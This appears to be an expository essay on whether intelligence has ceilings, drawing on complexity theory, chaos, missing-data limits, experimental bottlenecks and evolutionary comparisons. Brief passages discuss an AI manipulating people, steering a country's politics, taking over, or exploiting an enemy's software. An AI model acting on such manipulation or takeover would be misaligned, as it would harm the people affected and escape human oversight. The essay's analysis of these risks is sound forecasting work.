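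The computer scientist Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 1.9 million places around the world that is less than 0.05% longer than the shortest possible one. Nobody knows the shortest tour, but mathematicians can calculate a minimum length from an easier version of the traveling salesman problem, in which the salesman may, loosely speaking, travel along fractions of roads. No real tour can be shorter than the best fractional one, so even a superintelligence could not shorten Helsgaun's tour by as much as 0.05%. This limit can't be inferred from the problem's NP-hardness, and forecasters who relied on NP-hardness might have guessed that good routes for a million cities were impossible to find in practice.

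Approximation can be hard too. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three conditions on true-or-false variables, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". A clause is satisfied if at least one of its conditions holds. MAX-3SAT is the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. If someone sets each variable by tossing a coin, a clause fails only when all three conditions are false, which has probability 1/8, so coin tosses satisfy 7/8 of the clauses on average. A simple algorithm guarantees at least 7/8 by setting one variable at a time and always choosing the value that keeps the expected number of satisfied clauses highest.

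Johan Håstad proved in *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results* (2001) that, for logical formulas with exactly three distinct variables in each clause, it is NP-hard to guarantee satisfying any fixed fraction of the clauses above 7/8, even when every clause can be satisfied at once. Setting each variable by a coin toss satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, so unless P equals NP, not even a superintelligence will have an efficient method that guarantees a higher fixed fraction.

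This apparently low ceiling is a worst-case result. Håstad's theorem shows that, if P and NP differ, any given efficient program fails on some formulas, but it does not show that people will come across those formulas. On the random formulas that researchers commonly use as tests, programs that start from a random setting and keep flipping variables to fix unsatisfied clauses usually satisfy nearly all the clauses.

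The travelling salesman problem also has versions that are hard to approximate. Sanjeev Arora proved in 1996 that, for cities on a flat map, an efficient algorithm can get within any chosen percentage of the shortest tour. If the distances can be arbitrary numbers, guaranteeing a tour within any fixed multiple of the shortest is NP-hard. A forecaster therefore needs to know which inputs a task involves to make use of a hardness result.

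### When an exact limit is empty in practice

Genewein and colleagues accept that complexity theory limits any superintelligence but think such negative results may be "somewhat vacuous in practice". No computer will search the whole game tree of chess, for example, but programs play extremely well without doing so. A negative result that is useful in practice would concern problems that are hard to solve and have no good approximate solution, and theorists know much less about those.

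Cryptography probably comes closest to providing a mathematical limit that would constrain advanced AI in practice. Cryptographers generate random problems that seem hard almost every time, and a nearly correct key usually fails to decrypt anything. But nobody has proved that practical ciphers are secure, and their security depends on assumptions stronger than the claim that P and NP differ.

Genewein and colleagues also argue that for many problems there may be no shortcut to knowing how good an approximation is possible or how much computation it takes. Someone may have to find the approximations and run them. Their model for this is Kolmogorov's structure function, which describes how much of a string of data x a program of limited length can explain:

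h(k) = the smallest log₂|S|, over all sets S that contain x and have a description of at most k bits

Here |S| is the number of strings in the set, so log₂|S| is the number of bits still needed to pick x out of it. The first million binary digits of π, for example, look random, so a description too short to specify π leaves almost a million bits unexplained. Once k is large enough for a short program that computes π, h(k) drops to zero. The earlier part of the curve shows no sign of this drop. Nikolai Vereshchagin and Paul Vitányi proved in 2004 that for some strings the curve can take almost any downward shape, and no program can calculate it in general.

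If progress on real tasks resembled this, a long plateau would be poor evidence of a ceiling, and researchers could not use theory to locate the next gain. But the argument has the same weakness as the results it is used to criticise, because its theorem covers every possible string, and the tasks people care about may be much more predictable. Genewein and colleagues point to some evidence that they are. Fitted formulas have often predicted the performance of larger models in the same family well, although they have failed in some settings.

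Genewein and colleagues conclude that predicting what a superintelligence can do may require starting from measurements and using theory as a complement. The traveling salesman example supports this conclusion, because Helsgaun had to run a program to find out how short a tour was possible, and theory then showed that any better tour could be only slightly shorter.

### Is human-like thinking too hard to learn?

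Iris van Rooij and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion from complexity theory in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They claim that no practical method can produce human-like cognition by learning from human data. They imagine an engineer who has an ideal learning method and as many samples of human behaviour as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. She must produce a program of limited size that behaves like a human in new situations, but only slightly more often than chance. They prove that a method which could always do this efficiently could also solve NP-hard problems efficiently with the help of random choices, which almost no expert believes is possible.

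*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (Michael Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof requires the engineer's method to cope with a very broad class of possible relations between situations and behaviour, some of them deliberately difficult. Humans produce one particular relation, and nobody has shown that it is a difficult one. Guerzhoy argues that a repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the tendency of every real learning system to favour some patterns over others.

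Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof in its present form. If the class of possible data can be as broad as the proof allows, the same reasoning would imply that learning to read handwritten digits is intractable, yet computers have done it for decades. The objection shows only that this theorem gives no reason to think human-like cognition is impossible to learn, not that it is easy to learn.

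### Limits that rest on conjectures

Some of these limits are proven, while others hold only if an unproven assumption is true.

| Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| The halting problem, the no-free-lunch theorems, Legg's theorem on predictors, AIXI's optimality | Nothing beyond standard mathematics |
| No machine can compute what a Turing machine cannot | That known physics is right on this point |
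| No efficient exact algorithm for the travelling salesman problem, and no efficient guarantee above 7/8 for MAX-3SAT | P and NP differ |
| Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem | Efficient algorithms cannot solve NP-hard problems even with random choices |
| 3SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c above zero | This is itself a conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis |

The last of these is now in serious doubt. Even if P and NP differ, an NP-hard problem might take only 2^√n steps, far fewer than 2ⁿ when n is large. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, rules out such running times for 3SAT, where n is the number of variables. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted more than 800 papers that assume this hypothesis or a stronger one.

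On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted it. Both claim an algorithm for 3SAT with a running time of

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

where the O stands for an unstated constant factor. As n increases, the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n, which contradicts the hypothesis.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's two methods with a small example. Three switches have to obey two rules, "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". Five of the eight possible settings obey both. Because both rules involve switch 2, we can't get this number by counting the settings for each rule separately and multiplying. The method replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a blend, (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3, and the count becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the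 second rule involves only switch 3, so the two rules are independent and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. The slope there is −2, so following the line back to T = 0 gives the true answer, 5. For large formulas the algorithm does the same with a more complicated curve, and most of the computation goes into calculating its slopes.

The refutation will probably hold up, but by 28 November no human expert had confirmed either proof. Both companies verified a version of the result in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line. According to Novaknown, OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower algorithm than the one in its paper, but that algorithm would still refute the hypothesis. Anthropic used AI models to check that its Lean proof matched the printed one. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are organising an independent review and have not given a verdict. Fortnow calls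 the hypothesis "toast" in Computational Complexity but has not verified the proof himself. Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis in public, told AFP that he felt vindicated (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*).

Even if the proofs are correct, most of the hardness results that depended on the hypothesis need only small changes. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) replace it with the weaker Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. For 3SAT, the weaker hypothesis rules out a running time of 2^(n^(1−ε)) for every fixed ε above zero. This excludes 2^√n but is compatible with the new algorithms. Many of the old bounds survive with a slightly smaller exponent. The Satisfiability Hypothesis is also unproven, and Brunner and colleagues suggest which assumptions to try if it fails.

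The new algorithms do not affect NP-hardness, so Håstad's theorem still holds. In theory, some problems could be solved faster. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives the example of finding the largest group of points in a network with no direct links between them. Fortnow notes that the travelling salesman problem would not be solved faster, because translating it into 3SAT adds too many variables.

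The practical effect is smaller still. Dias and Lima calculate that if the unstated constant were 3, OpenAI's general bound would beat trying every setting only for formulas with more than about 10¹²⁶ variables, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. They also worked out the actual constants for formulas with at most a few clauses per variable, where the proof guarantees an improvement only when the number of variables and clauses takes more than a billion binary digits to write. A later algorithm might do much better. For now, a forecaster who relied on the hypothesis has to switch to a weaker assumption but has no reason to change any estimate of what an AI could compute.

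## The case that the world limits intelligence near the human level

An AI with unlimited computing power would still have to act in a world it can't fully observe, and wait to see the results of its actions. Some researchers think these constraints matter more than any limit on computation. In their view, humans already come close to the best possible performance on many important tasks, because the results depend on events nobody can predict, data nobody has, experiments that take years, or the cooperation of other people.

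### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Heninger and Johnson base their case on chaos theory, which studies systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. If the first measurement is off by δ and errors grow at a rate λ, the error after a time t is δe^(λt). A forecast stops being useful when this reaches some tolerance Δ. Solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Suppose errors in a system double every two days, a growth rate λ of about 0.35 per day, and a forecast is useful until the error reaches 32 times its original size. That takes five doublings, so the forecast horizon is ten days. Instruments a thousand times more precise would extend the horizon by ln(1,000)/0.35, or about 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement would add only 20 more. If human forecasters already had the right equations, a superintelligence limited to the original instruments could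 not forecast beyond ten days, however well it reasoned.

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates how quickly a pinball's path becomes unpredictable. Each time the ball hits one of the round disks on the table, the uncertainty in its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks. Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by about four bounces.

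Computer models have errors of their own. Stochastic Lifestyle's *How chaotic is chaos?* criticises papers that claim accurate machine-learning forecasts of chaotic systems, because even a model trained to an error of one part in 100 million soon departs from the true path.

For the atmosphere, the limit may be stricter than the formula implies. Palmer (2024) writes in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* that turbulent fluids seem to have a fixed horizon beyond which nobody can predict them, no matter how small the initial uncertainty. Small eddies change faster than large ones, so a smaller error grows faster at first. If the first thousandfold improvement in measurement extended forecasts by 20 days, and each later one added half as much as the one before, the total gain would never exceed 40 days.

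Short-range forecasts still work in chaotic systems, and in simpler ones the statistics are predictable too. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next year, but climate records give the odds. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might predict such statistics better than people and might find patterns that people have missed. In some systems, however, the statistics themselves change chaotically or depend on exactly how the system started, which makes them unpredictable too.

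### Chaos in the brain

Heninger and Johnson are most interested in what chaos implies about people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons behave chaotically in some circumstances but not in others. Nobody knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies atomic-scale uncertainty into different behaviour. AI Impacts describes the answer on its wiki as "less clear than we had hoped", though chaos is at least possible on almost every scale that matters for behaviour.

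Heninger and Johnson nevertheless think that chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable. If so, even a superintelligence could not always foresee how a person would respond to what it said, which would make precise, long-term manipulation harder. But calculating the prediction horizon requires knowing how fast errors grow, and without that rate for human behaviour, the horizon could be anything from seconds to years. Many manipulators also don't need precision. For example, a fraudster who emails a million people only needs to know roughly what fraction will reply.

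Simulating a whole brain would be one way to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a typical human on most cognitive tasks. The simulation is practical only if a few variables can stand in for each neuron. If a neuron is itself chaotic, the simulation might have to include its proteins, and if those amplify smaller uncertainties, perhaps even the quantum mechanics of its atoms. Heninger and Johnson treat brain simulation as an upper bound on the difficulty of AGI, so if simulation is harder than expected, AGI might be too.

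This second conclusion is weaker now that AI systems prove theorems and translate large programs without simulating a brain. A simulated mind would also only have to think in a way that some person could, rather than do exactly what the original person would have done.

### Steering without predicting

Someone who can intervene in a system may not need to predict it far ahead. One reader of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* objected that Heninger draws a conclusion about how well anyone can play from a calculation for a table with no player, when real players have flippers. Another reader, commenting on Heninger and Johnson's post, noted that experts keep the ball where they can control it and avoid the more chaotic parts of the table. Heninger also says that players improve by avoiding the chaos, but he concludes that the chaos still limits how skilled they can become.

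A controller can steer the system whose errors double every two days by looking only one day ahead. The errors grow by 41% a day, so if the controller measures the system every morning and pushes it back to within one unit of a target, the system will be at most 1.41 units away by the next morning. This remains true for as long as the controller keeps working, even though nobody could predict where the system would be in two months if left alone. People similarly keep a broomstick balanced on one hand without knowing which way it would fall.

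Steering a system requires more than predicting it. The controller needs current measurements, a way to act before errors grow too large, and enough force to correct them, and it has to keep making corrections indefinitely. To keep a country's politics on a chosen course for ten years, an AI would have to intervene repeatedly, and each intervention would give people a chance to notice.

The forum post *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* argues that chaos would limit what a superintelligence could do but wouldn't stop it from outsmarting humanity and taking over. The steering argument supports that conclusion. Chaos puts a low ceiling on long-range prediction, but it puts one on skill in general only where an agent can't keep intervening.

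### Questions that the data cannot answer

Even in a perfectly regular world, the available data may not contain the answer to a question. Econometricians call this an identification problem when more data of the same kind would not help. Dominitz and Manski (2025) use missing data as their main example in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*.

Suppose that a pollster asks all 1,000 voters in a town whether they support a new bridge. Of the 600 who answer, 330 say yes. If none of the other 400 support the bridge, its true support is 33%. If all of them do, it is 73%. Every figure in between also fits the data, and no amount of reasoning about the 600 answers can narrow the range. In general, if a share r of the population answers and a share p of those say yes, the true share is between

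rp and rp + (1 − r)

The width of this range, 1 − r, is the share of people who did not answer. Polling a million voters instead of a thousand would leave it unchanged if the same proportion refused.

Real polls can be much worse. In a May 2024 poll that Dominitz and Manski discuss, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted responded. From the answers alone, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%.

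Pollsters get a single number by assuming that people who don't respond are like similar people who do. In the bridge example, this gives 55%. A weaker assumption is that the two groups differ by at most ten percentage points. Support among the 400 who didn't respond is then between 45% and 65%, which puts overall support between 51% and 59%. If the assumption holds, a majority wants the bridge. Stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions but make them less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

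The same problem arises whenever someone asks what would have happened otherwise. A doctor can see how a patient did on one drug but never how the same patient would have done on another. Assigning drugs at random allows a fair comparison between groups, but the missing-data problem returns if patients drop out or stop taking their pills. Climate scientists can observe only one climate history, and several models can fit it about equally well. Dominitz and Manski also count extrapolation from one population to another as a missing-data problem. By that standard, any forecast about AI systems that nobody has built yet is one too.

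The range of possible answers follows from arithmetic, so it applies to any mind. Dominitz and Manski also make a more debatable claim, that AI systems based on current machine learning won't be better than humans at finding credible assumptions to narrow that range. They base this on the machine-learning research they found, which mostly fills gaps in the data with invented values, much as social scientists do, and never uses weak assumptions that leave a range of answers. They don't rule out that a different kind of AI might do better.

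This evidence is more about how researchers have handled gaps in data sets than about what an AI could work out from a poll. A model that has read the econometrics literature can use the weaker assumptions too. More importantly, an AI that can act may be able to collect the missing data. Dominitz and Manski suggest contacting some of the people who did not respond and comparing polls with election results. If the town's pollster persuaded 300 of the 400 silent voters to answer, the range would shrink from 40 percentage points to 10. An AI that could conduct thousands of telephone interviews at once might do this more cheaply than a human team.

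### Waiting for experiments

Collecting new data takes time, and thinking faster doesn't always speed it up. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, discussed this in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). An excerpt in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) introduces his idea of "marginal returns to intelligence", which borrows a term from economics. For example, an air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots achieves little once it has run out of planes. Amodei proposes asking of any task, "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?"

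He names five factors that can hold back even very intelligent systems, which an online simulator, *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, applies to fields such as drug discovery:

- The outside world runs at its own speed. Cells and animals take time to grow.
- Data may be lacking. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict much better than people already can.
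- People impose constraints, including laws and ethical rules, and may resist change.
- Physical laws set absolute limits.

In the Google DeepMind report, Genewein and colleagues make the related point that some experiments can run only in real time. For example, directly testing whether an implant still works after ten years takes ten years.

Suppose developing a drug takes ten years, four of them spent thinking and six waiting for cells, animals and patients to respond. Infinitely fast thinking would reduce the total to six years, a speedup of only about 1.7 times. Making the project ten times faster would also require reducing the waiting to a year or less.

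Amodei predicts that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. This AI, which he describes again in *The Adolescence of Technology*, is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. He thinks factors other than intelligence severely limit what it can do at first, but that over time it finds ways around many of them. For instance, researchers might build a better instrument, or learn from cells in a dish what they once had to learn from live animals. He uses these factors to estimate how fast progress could be, and his estimate is far above the current human rate.

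Better-designed experiments can also extract more information from each trial. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 blood samples contains a virus and that each test takes a week. A laboratory that tests the samples one after another will need about 500 weeks on average. A cleverer laboratory numbers the samples in binary, which takes ten digits, and makes ten mixtures. The first contains a little of every sample whose first digit is 1, the second a little of every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. It tests all ten mixtures in the same week, and the positive results show which digits of the infected sample's number are 1.

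The cleverer design saves almost ten years, but no design could do much better, because distinguishing 1,000 possibilities takes at least ten yes-or-no tests and each test still takes a week. The benefit of more intelligence in a real science therefore depends on how wasteful its current experiments are, and on whether later experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Nobody has good estimates of either for science as a whole.

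### Human ability includes its tools

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends partly on what counts as human ability. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that modern people differ from people who lived before technology mostly in knowledge and tools, and very little in biology. A fair comparison is therefore between an AI and trained people who use AI themselves.

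Alexander had replied that evolution on the African savanna put no pressure on humans to get the best possible score in a forecasting contest, so there is no reason to think they reached it. In a 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they never claimed biology had brought humans to the limit, and that they don't believe a savanna dweller brought to the present could predict elections.

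They expect few real-world tasks to resemble chess, where an enormous amount of calculation gives a computer a decisive advantage. Where the calculation is fairly simple and chance accounts for most of the remaining error, they argue, a trained team with basic software can already get almost everything useful out of the data. They put political forecasting and persuasion in this category, though they accept that better polls would lower the irreducible error.

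Counting AI tools as part of human ability makes the claim harder to test. Suppose an AI does all the work on a task and its human partner just forwards the answer. The pair performs exactly as well as the AI alone, so the AI hasn't outperformed "humans with tools", even though the human contributed nothing. Testing whether human skill still matters would require comparing the AI's results with and without the person. Narayanan and Kapoor partly avoid this problem by specifying "simple automated tools" in their prediction about forecasting, because a team limited to those could clearly lose to an AI.

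### Capability is not power

Even an AI that far outperformed people might not be able to change much. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's environment. According to a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), "slippery" talk of intelligence and superintelligence has made it harder to reason about advanced AI, and separating capability from power shows why human labour would not become superfluous. An AI with a brilliant plan for a factory can do nothing with it until somebody gives it money, machinery or authority. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep most of the control over such resources, and more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI.

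In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that many limits on an AI's power are, and should be, outside the system. An AI therefore can't remove them by improving its own design. The guide divides the path from invention to social effect into four stages: researchers develop a capability, companies build products from it, users learn to work with them, and organisations and laws adapt. The last stage can take decades. American air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. Earlier stages can also be slow. In 2025, almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day.

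This part of the argument doesn't require a low ceiling on any task. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI's effects will be gradual even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly, so a new breakthrough would not count against their view. By the same logic, slow adoption isn't evidence that a capability has reached its limit. They acknowledge that their thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves repeatedly.

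The best answer to the argument that human control will limit AI is that people have reasons to hand over power, and those reasons get stronger as AI becomes more capable. If an AI buys raw materials more cheaply than a company's managers can, the company will be tempted to let it spend money without asking. Competitors that insist on human approval may then lose business. Unlike the prediction horizon of a chaotic system, these limits last only as long as people choose to keep them.

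### How near is the limit?

Some researchers suspect that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. In posts quoted by Asia Times, François Chollet, who specialises in measuring what AI can do, describes intelligence as a "conversion ratio" with an upper limit. He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder, which hardly changes the ball once it is nearly spherical. He thinks smart humans aren't quite at the limit, and that machines will have other advantages, including much faster processing. On this view, a machine that turns experience into skill only slightly more efficiently than a person could still acquire far more skill, because it could take in thousands of times as much experience.

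Toby Walsh points to Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain only about 100 to 250 stable relationships, as a limit that emerges from the complexity of brains and societies. He suggests that intelligence might have similar limits, but sees no reason to suppose that they are either close to the human level or far above it. Yampolskiy replies, as he does about physical limits, that these limits may be too distant to matter.

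Neither gives a way to measure the distance. There is evidence about particular tasks, though, and it differs from task to task. Protein folding turned out to leave a lot of room for improvement over unaided human thought, while predicting the exact path of a pinball after 15 bounces leaves almost none for anyone. Walsh's agnosticism would be the right attitude if "intelligence" had a single ceiling and nobody had any evidence about it.

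The danger a superintelligence would pose depends on how many important skills have a ceiling near the human level and how many have one far above it. AI Impacts reasons that people might not be at much of a disadvantage if they were already close to the ceiling on lots of skills, perhaps with help from specialised AI, but that the disadvantage would be serious if they were far below it on many important ones. Low ceilings offer limited protection in a conflict, because the stronger side can often choose where to compete. An AI that could forecast a war no better than a good analyst might still find flaws in the enemy's software faster than human engineers could repair them.

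## The case for extrapolating from gaps between weaker and stronger minds

Nobody has observed a mind much more capable than the best human minds, but we can compare many pairs of minds in which one is clearly more capable. Forecasters who extrapolate from these gaps argue that the stronger minds achieved more because of their known advantages, so a mind with even greater advantages of the same kind should achieve more still.

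This argument assumes that the difference in achievement came from the difference between the minds, not from something else such as better schooling or more helpers. It also assumes that the relationship continues above the human level, although all the evidence comes from that level or below.

### From chimpanzees to humans

Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, but only humans have been to the Moon. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) uses this gap to ask how much intelligence a mind could gain by improving itself.

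Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference in ability comes from better "algorithms", meaning how the brain processes information. Natural selection can enlarge an organ quickly, so if size were all that mattered, human intelligence would probably have evolved much sooner. Either way, the gap did not require a hundredfold larger brain, which counts against the idea that each step up in intelligence takes exponentially more hardware.

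The brain's energy use suggests that extra thinking remained useful as our ancestors evolved. A human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If more thinking were of little use, natural selection would favor saving that energy, and brains would shrink. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more useful.

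Yudkowsky also sees no slowdown in the fossil record. He counts 3.2 million years from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million from there to *Homo sapiens*. If returns had diminished steeply, the later step should have taken much longer. He admits the choice of species is arbitrary, but brain size also grew at a steady or slightly increasing rate.

Population genetics makes a hidden slowdown harder to believe. If a mutation gives its carriers a reproductive advantage of s, it has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population. When it does spread, it takes about

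2 ln(N)/s

generations, where N is the size of the population. With 10,000 individuals, a 1% advantage has a 2% chance of spreading and needs about 1,800 generations. A 0.1% advantage has a 0.2% chance and needs about 18,000. If successive improvements to the brain had brought ever smaller benefits, its evolution would have almost stopped.

However, the formula concerns how many children people have, and a small gain in intelligence could bring a large gain in children if everyone wanted the cleverest mate. Natural selection may also have acted more strongly on brains as our ancestors came to depend on them, so the later progress may have taken more selection than the dates suggest. Yudkowsky accepts both points but thinks they leave little room for sharply diminishing returns. He also notes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do. Perhaps more intelligence stopped leading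 to many more children (John von Neumann, often called the cleverest person of the twentieth century, had one child), or perhaps still larger brains stopped adding much intelligence.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a related argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). By evolutionary standards, humans built a technological civilisation soon after they became able to, so we are more likely to be near the minimum intelligence required than near the maximum that biology allows. This is a good reason to doubt that general intelligence has a ceiling at the human level, but we can't use it to estimate how far above us the ceiling is.

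### How much of the gap is culture?

Reaching the Moon took hundreds of thousands of people and centuries of written knowledge, so comparing the achievements of humans and chimpanzees exaggerates the difference between one human brain and one chimpanzee brain. If humans pulled ahead mainly because they became able to accumulate knowledge, that may have been a one-time gain that a bigger brain could not repeat.

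A small difference in ability could have been enough to start this process. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gives an example in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through ten people on average before someone gets it wrong. If the chance is 95%, it passes through 20. Simulations Ngo cites suggest that the usefulness of culture rises exponentially with the accuracy of copying. One reader replied that this applies to each skill separately. Easy skills would start to spread long before difficult ones, so culture as a whole might still grow gradually.

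Yudkowsky agrees that humans crossed a threshold but doubts that we are far past it. People pass on knowledge slowly, through speech and years of schooling, while copies of an AI could directly share what they have learned. He concedes that going from accumulating no knowledge to accumulating a little might matter far more than going from a little to a lot, but the printing press seems to have brought very large gains to societies that already had writing.

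General thinking may have a similar threshold. A mind that can follow any set of instructions can in principle work through any computation, so perhaps minds above the human level would only be faster. Yudkowsky replies that many people try to learn linear algebra and fail. With endless time and paper, such a person could simulate von Neumann's brain by hand and still not understand linear algebra.

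The culture argument is a good reason not to expect an AI with four times our brainpower to surpass us as far as we surpass chimpanzees. It is a weaker reason to expect a plateau, because an AI would start with the knowledge humans have accumulated and could add to it faster than we can.

### Natural selection did not select for technology

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objects instead that chimpanzees are poor at technology because they weren't selected for it. Natural selection favoured chimpanzees that left more offspring, and being slightly better at passing on knowledge may have done little to help with that. Companies, by contrast, select AI systems for usefulness at every stage, so the AI counterpart of a chimpanzee would already be doing valuable work. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes Christiano's conclusion that "progress in usefulness is much more likely to be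 linear".

One of Ngo's readers compared this to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra late and learns it quickly because of what she already knows. Her ability in algebra jumps, while her ability in physics, which she has studied all along, rises steadily.

Ngo considers three explanations for why other animals have so little culture and gives a rough probability that each is the most important:

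- Culture may be of little use to an animal until its other mental skills are good enough (40%).
- Culture may be useful, but natural selection has trouble rewarding it. Language needs both a speaker and a listener, and the listener has to trust the speaker (45%).
- Cultural skills may be too complex to evolve easily (15%).

The second explanation fits Christiano's argument best. If the first is right, AI systems might also improve suddenly once their other skills reach the necessary level. Ngo also doubts that developers will always pursue every simple change that would make their systems much more capable, and gives that a 30% chance. But he became only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff, because he considers the whole debate speculative.

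*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* also argues that humanity's leap had causes specific to evolution. One plausible cause is that culture let humans pass on what they learned, while most of what other animals learn is lost when they die. AI has never had this limitation, since developers can copy everything a model has learned into its successor.

These objections are mostly about how suddenly AI would improve, not how far. If Christiano is right, developers will see each level of ability before the next one arrives, but his argument gives no reason to think progress would stop at the human level.

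### From typical to outstanding people

Comparing people avoids many of the problems with comparing species. Two scientists have the same basic brain design and can read the same books, yet their output can differ enormously. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted scientific papers and found that the number of authors with n papers falls roughly as 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 have two and one has ten.

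Moderate differences in ability can produce large differences in output. The physicist William Shockley suggested in 1957 that publishing a paper depends on several abilities that multiply together, such as choosing a good problem, recognising a result and writing it up. If one scientist is 50% better than another at each of eight such steps, she will produce about 26 times as much (1.5⁸). Likewise, an AI moderately better than the best scientists at every step could be far more productive. But publication counts also reflect luck and money, because early success attracts funding, assistants and better students, which lead to more papers.

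Data on programmers have similar problems. In a 1968 experiment by Harold Sackman and colleagues, the slowest of a group of experienced programmers took 28 times as long as the fastest to debug the same program. Some of them worked directly at a terminal while others submitted their jobs and waited, so part of the gap came from their tools. Comparing only the fastest and slowest people in a group also exaggerates the usual difference. In 1999, Lutz Prechelt reanalysed the data together with later experiments and found that typical differences were much smaller.

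Even so, some people do much better work than others with nearly the same hardware. Yudkowsky points out that von Neumann's brain was less than twice the normal size, yet he was far more than twice as productive as an average scientist of his time. Small differences in how a brain is organised or trained can evidently matter a lot. This shows what is possible within the human range, but not whether similar changes would keep working above it.

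### What experts know

Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* approaches that question through research on expertise. It treats intelligence as the ability to learn from limited observations which actions will best achieve a goal. In the research it reviews, experts differ from beginners mainly in their mental representations, the stored patterns that guide what they notice, expect and do. Experts often recognise the right option immediately, without having to reason through the alternatives as beginners do.

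One of his examples is a firefighter whose crew was spraying water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was too hot and too quiet. He felt something was wrong and ordered everyone out, just before the floor collapsed. The fire had been burning in a basement he didn't know about. He noticed that the scene didn't fit the pattern long before he could explain why.

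Experts facing an unfamiliar situation imagine how it arose and what various actions would do. Sotala therefore considers how AI could improve on two parts of human expertise, pattern recognition and mental simulation. He accepts that prediction has real limits, but this does not mean that people are close to them. He concludes that AI could substantially improve on human intelligence, and that nobody can rule out that it will gain major real-world capabilities within a fairly short time.

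People develop good representations by practising with feedback, and some professions provide little of it. Sotala reproduces psychologist James Shanteau's 1992 list of fields in which experts perform well or badly. Weather forecasters, chess masters, accountants and livestock judges do well, while stock brokers, parole officers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts do badly. A weather forecaster makes the same kind of prediction repeatedly and soon learns whether it was right, but a parole officer who keeps someone in prison never learns whether that person would have committed another crime.

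Extrapolating from gaps can mislead when the gap is small. If experienced parole officers are little better than novices at predicting who will reoffend, a forecaster who extends that gap would predict that a superintelligence would also do little better. That could be true if reoffending depends mostly on what happens after release. But the officers may have failed to improve because they got too little feedback, in which case an AI trained on the records of a million former prisoners might do much better.

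### How long machines take to cross the human range

In the late 2000s Yudkowsky argued that the distance between a "village idiot" and Einstein is tiny on a scale that includes mice, chimpanzees and possible AI systems, because all humans have nearly the same brain. On this view, an AI that improves steadily should take a long time to reach the human range and then pass through it quickly.

AI Impacts tested this by measuring how long machines took to go from weak human performance to better than the best humans. They took about 49 years in chess and more than 30 in Go. Machines went from an untrained person's level to a trained person's level at recognising objects in photographs in about three years. So in some tasks, the human range is wide compared with the rate of progress.

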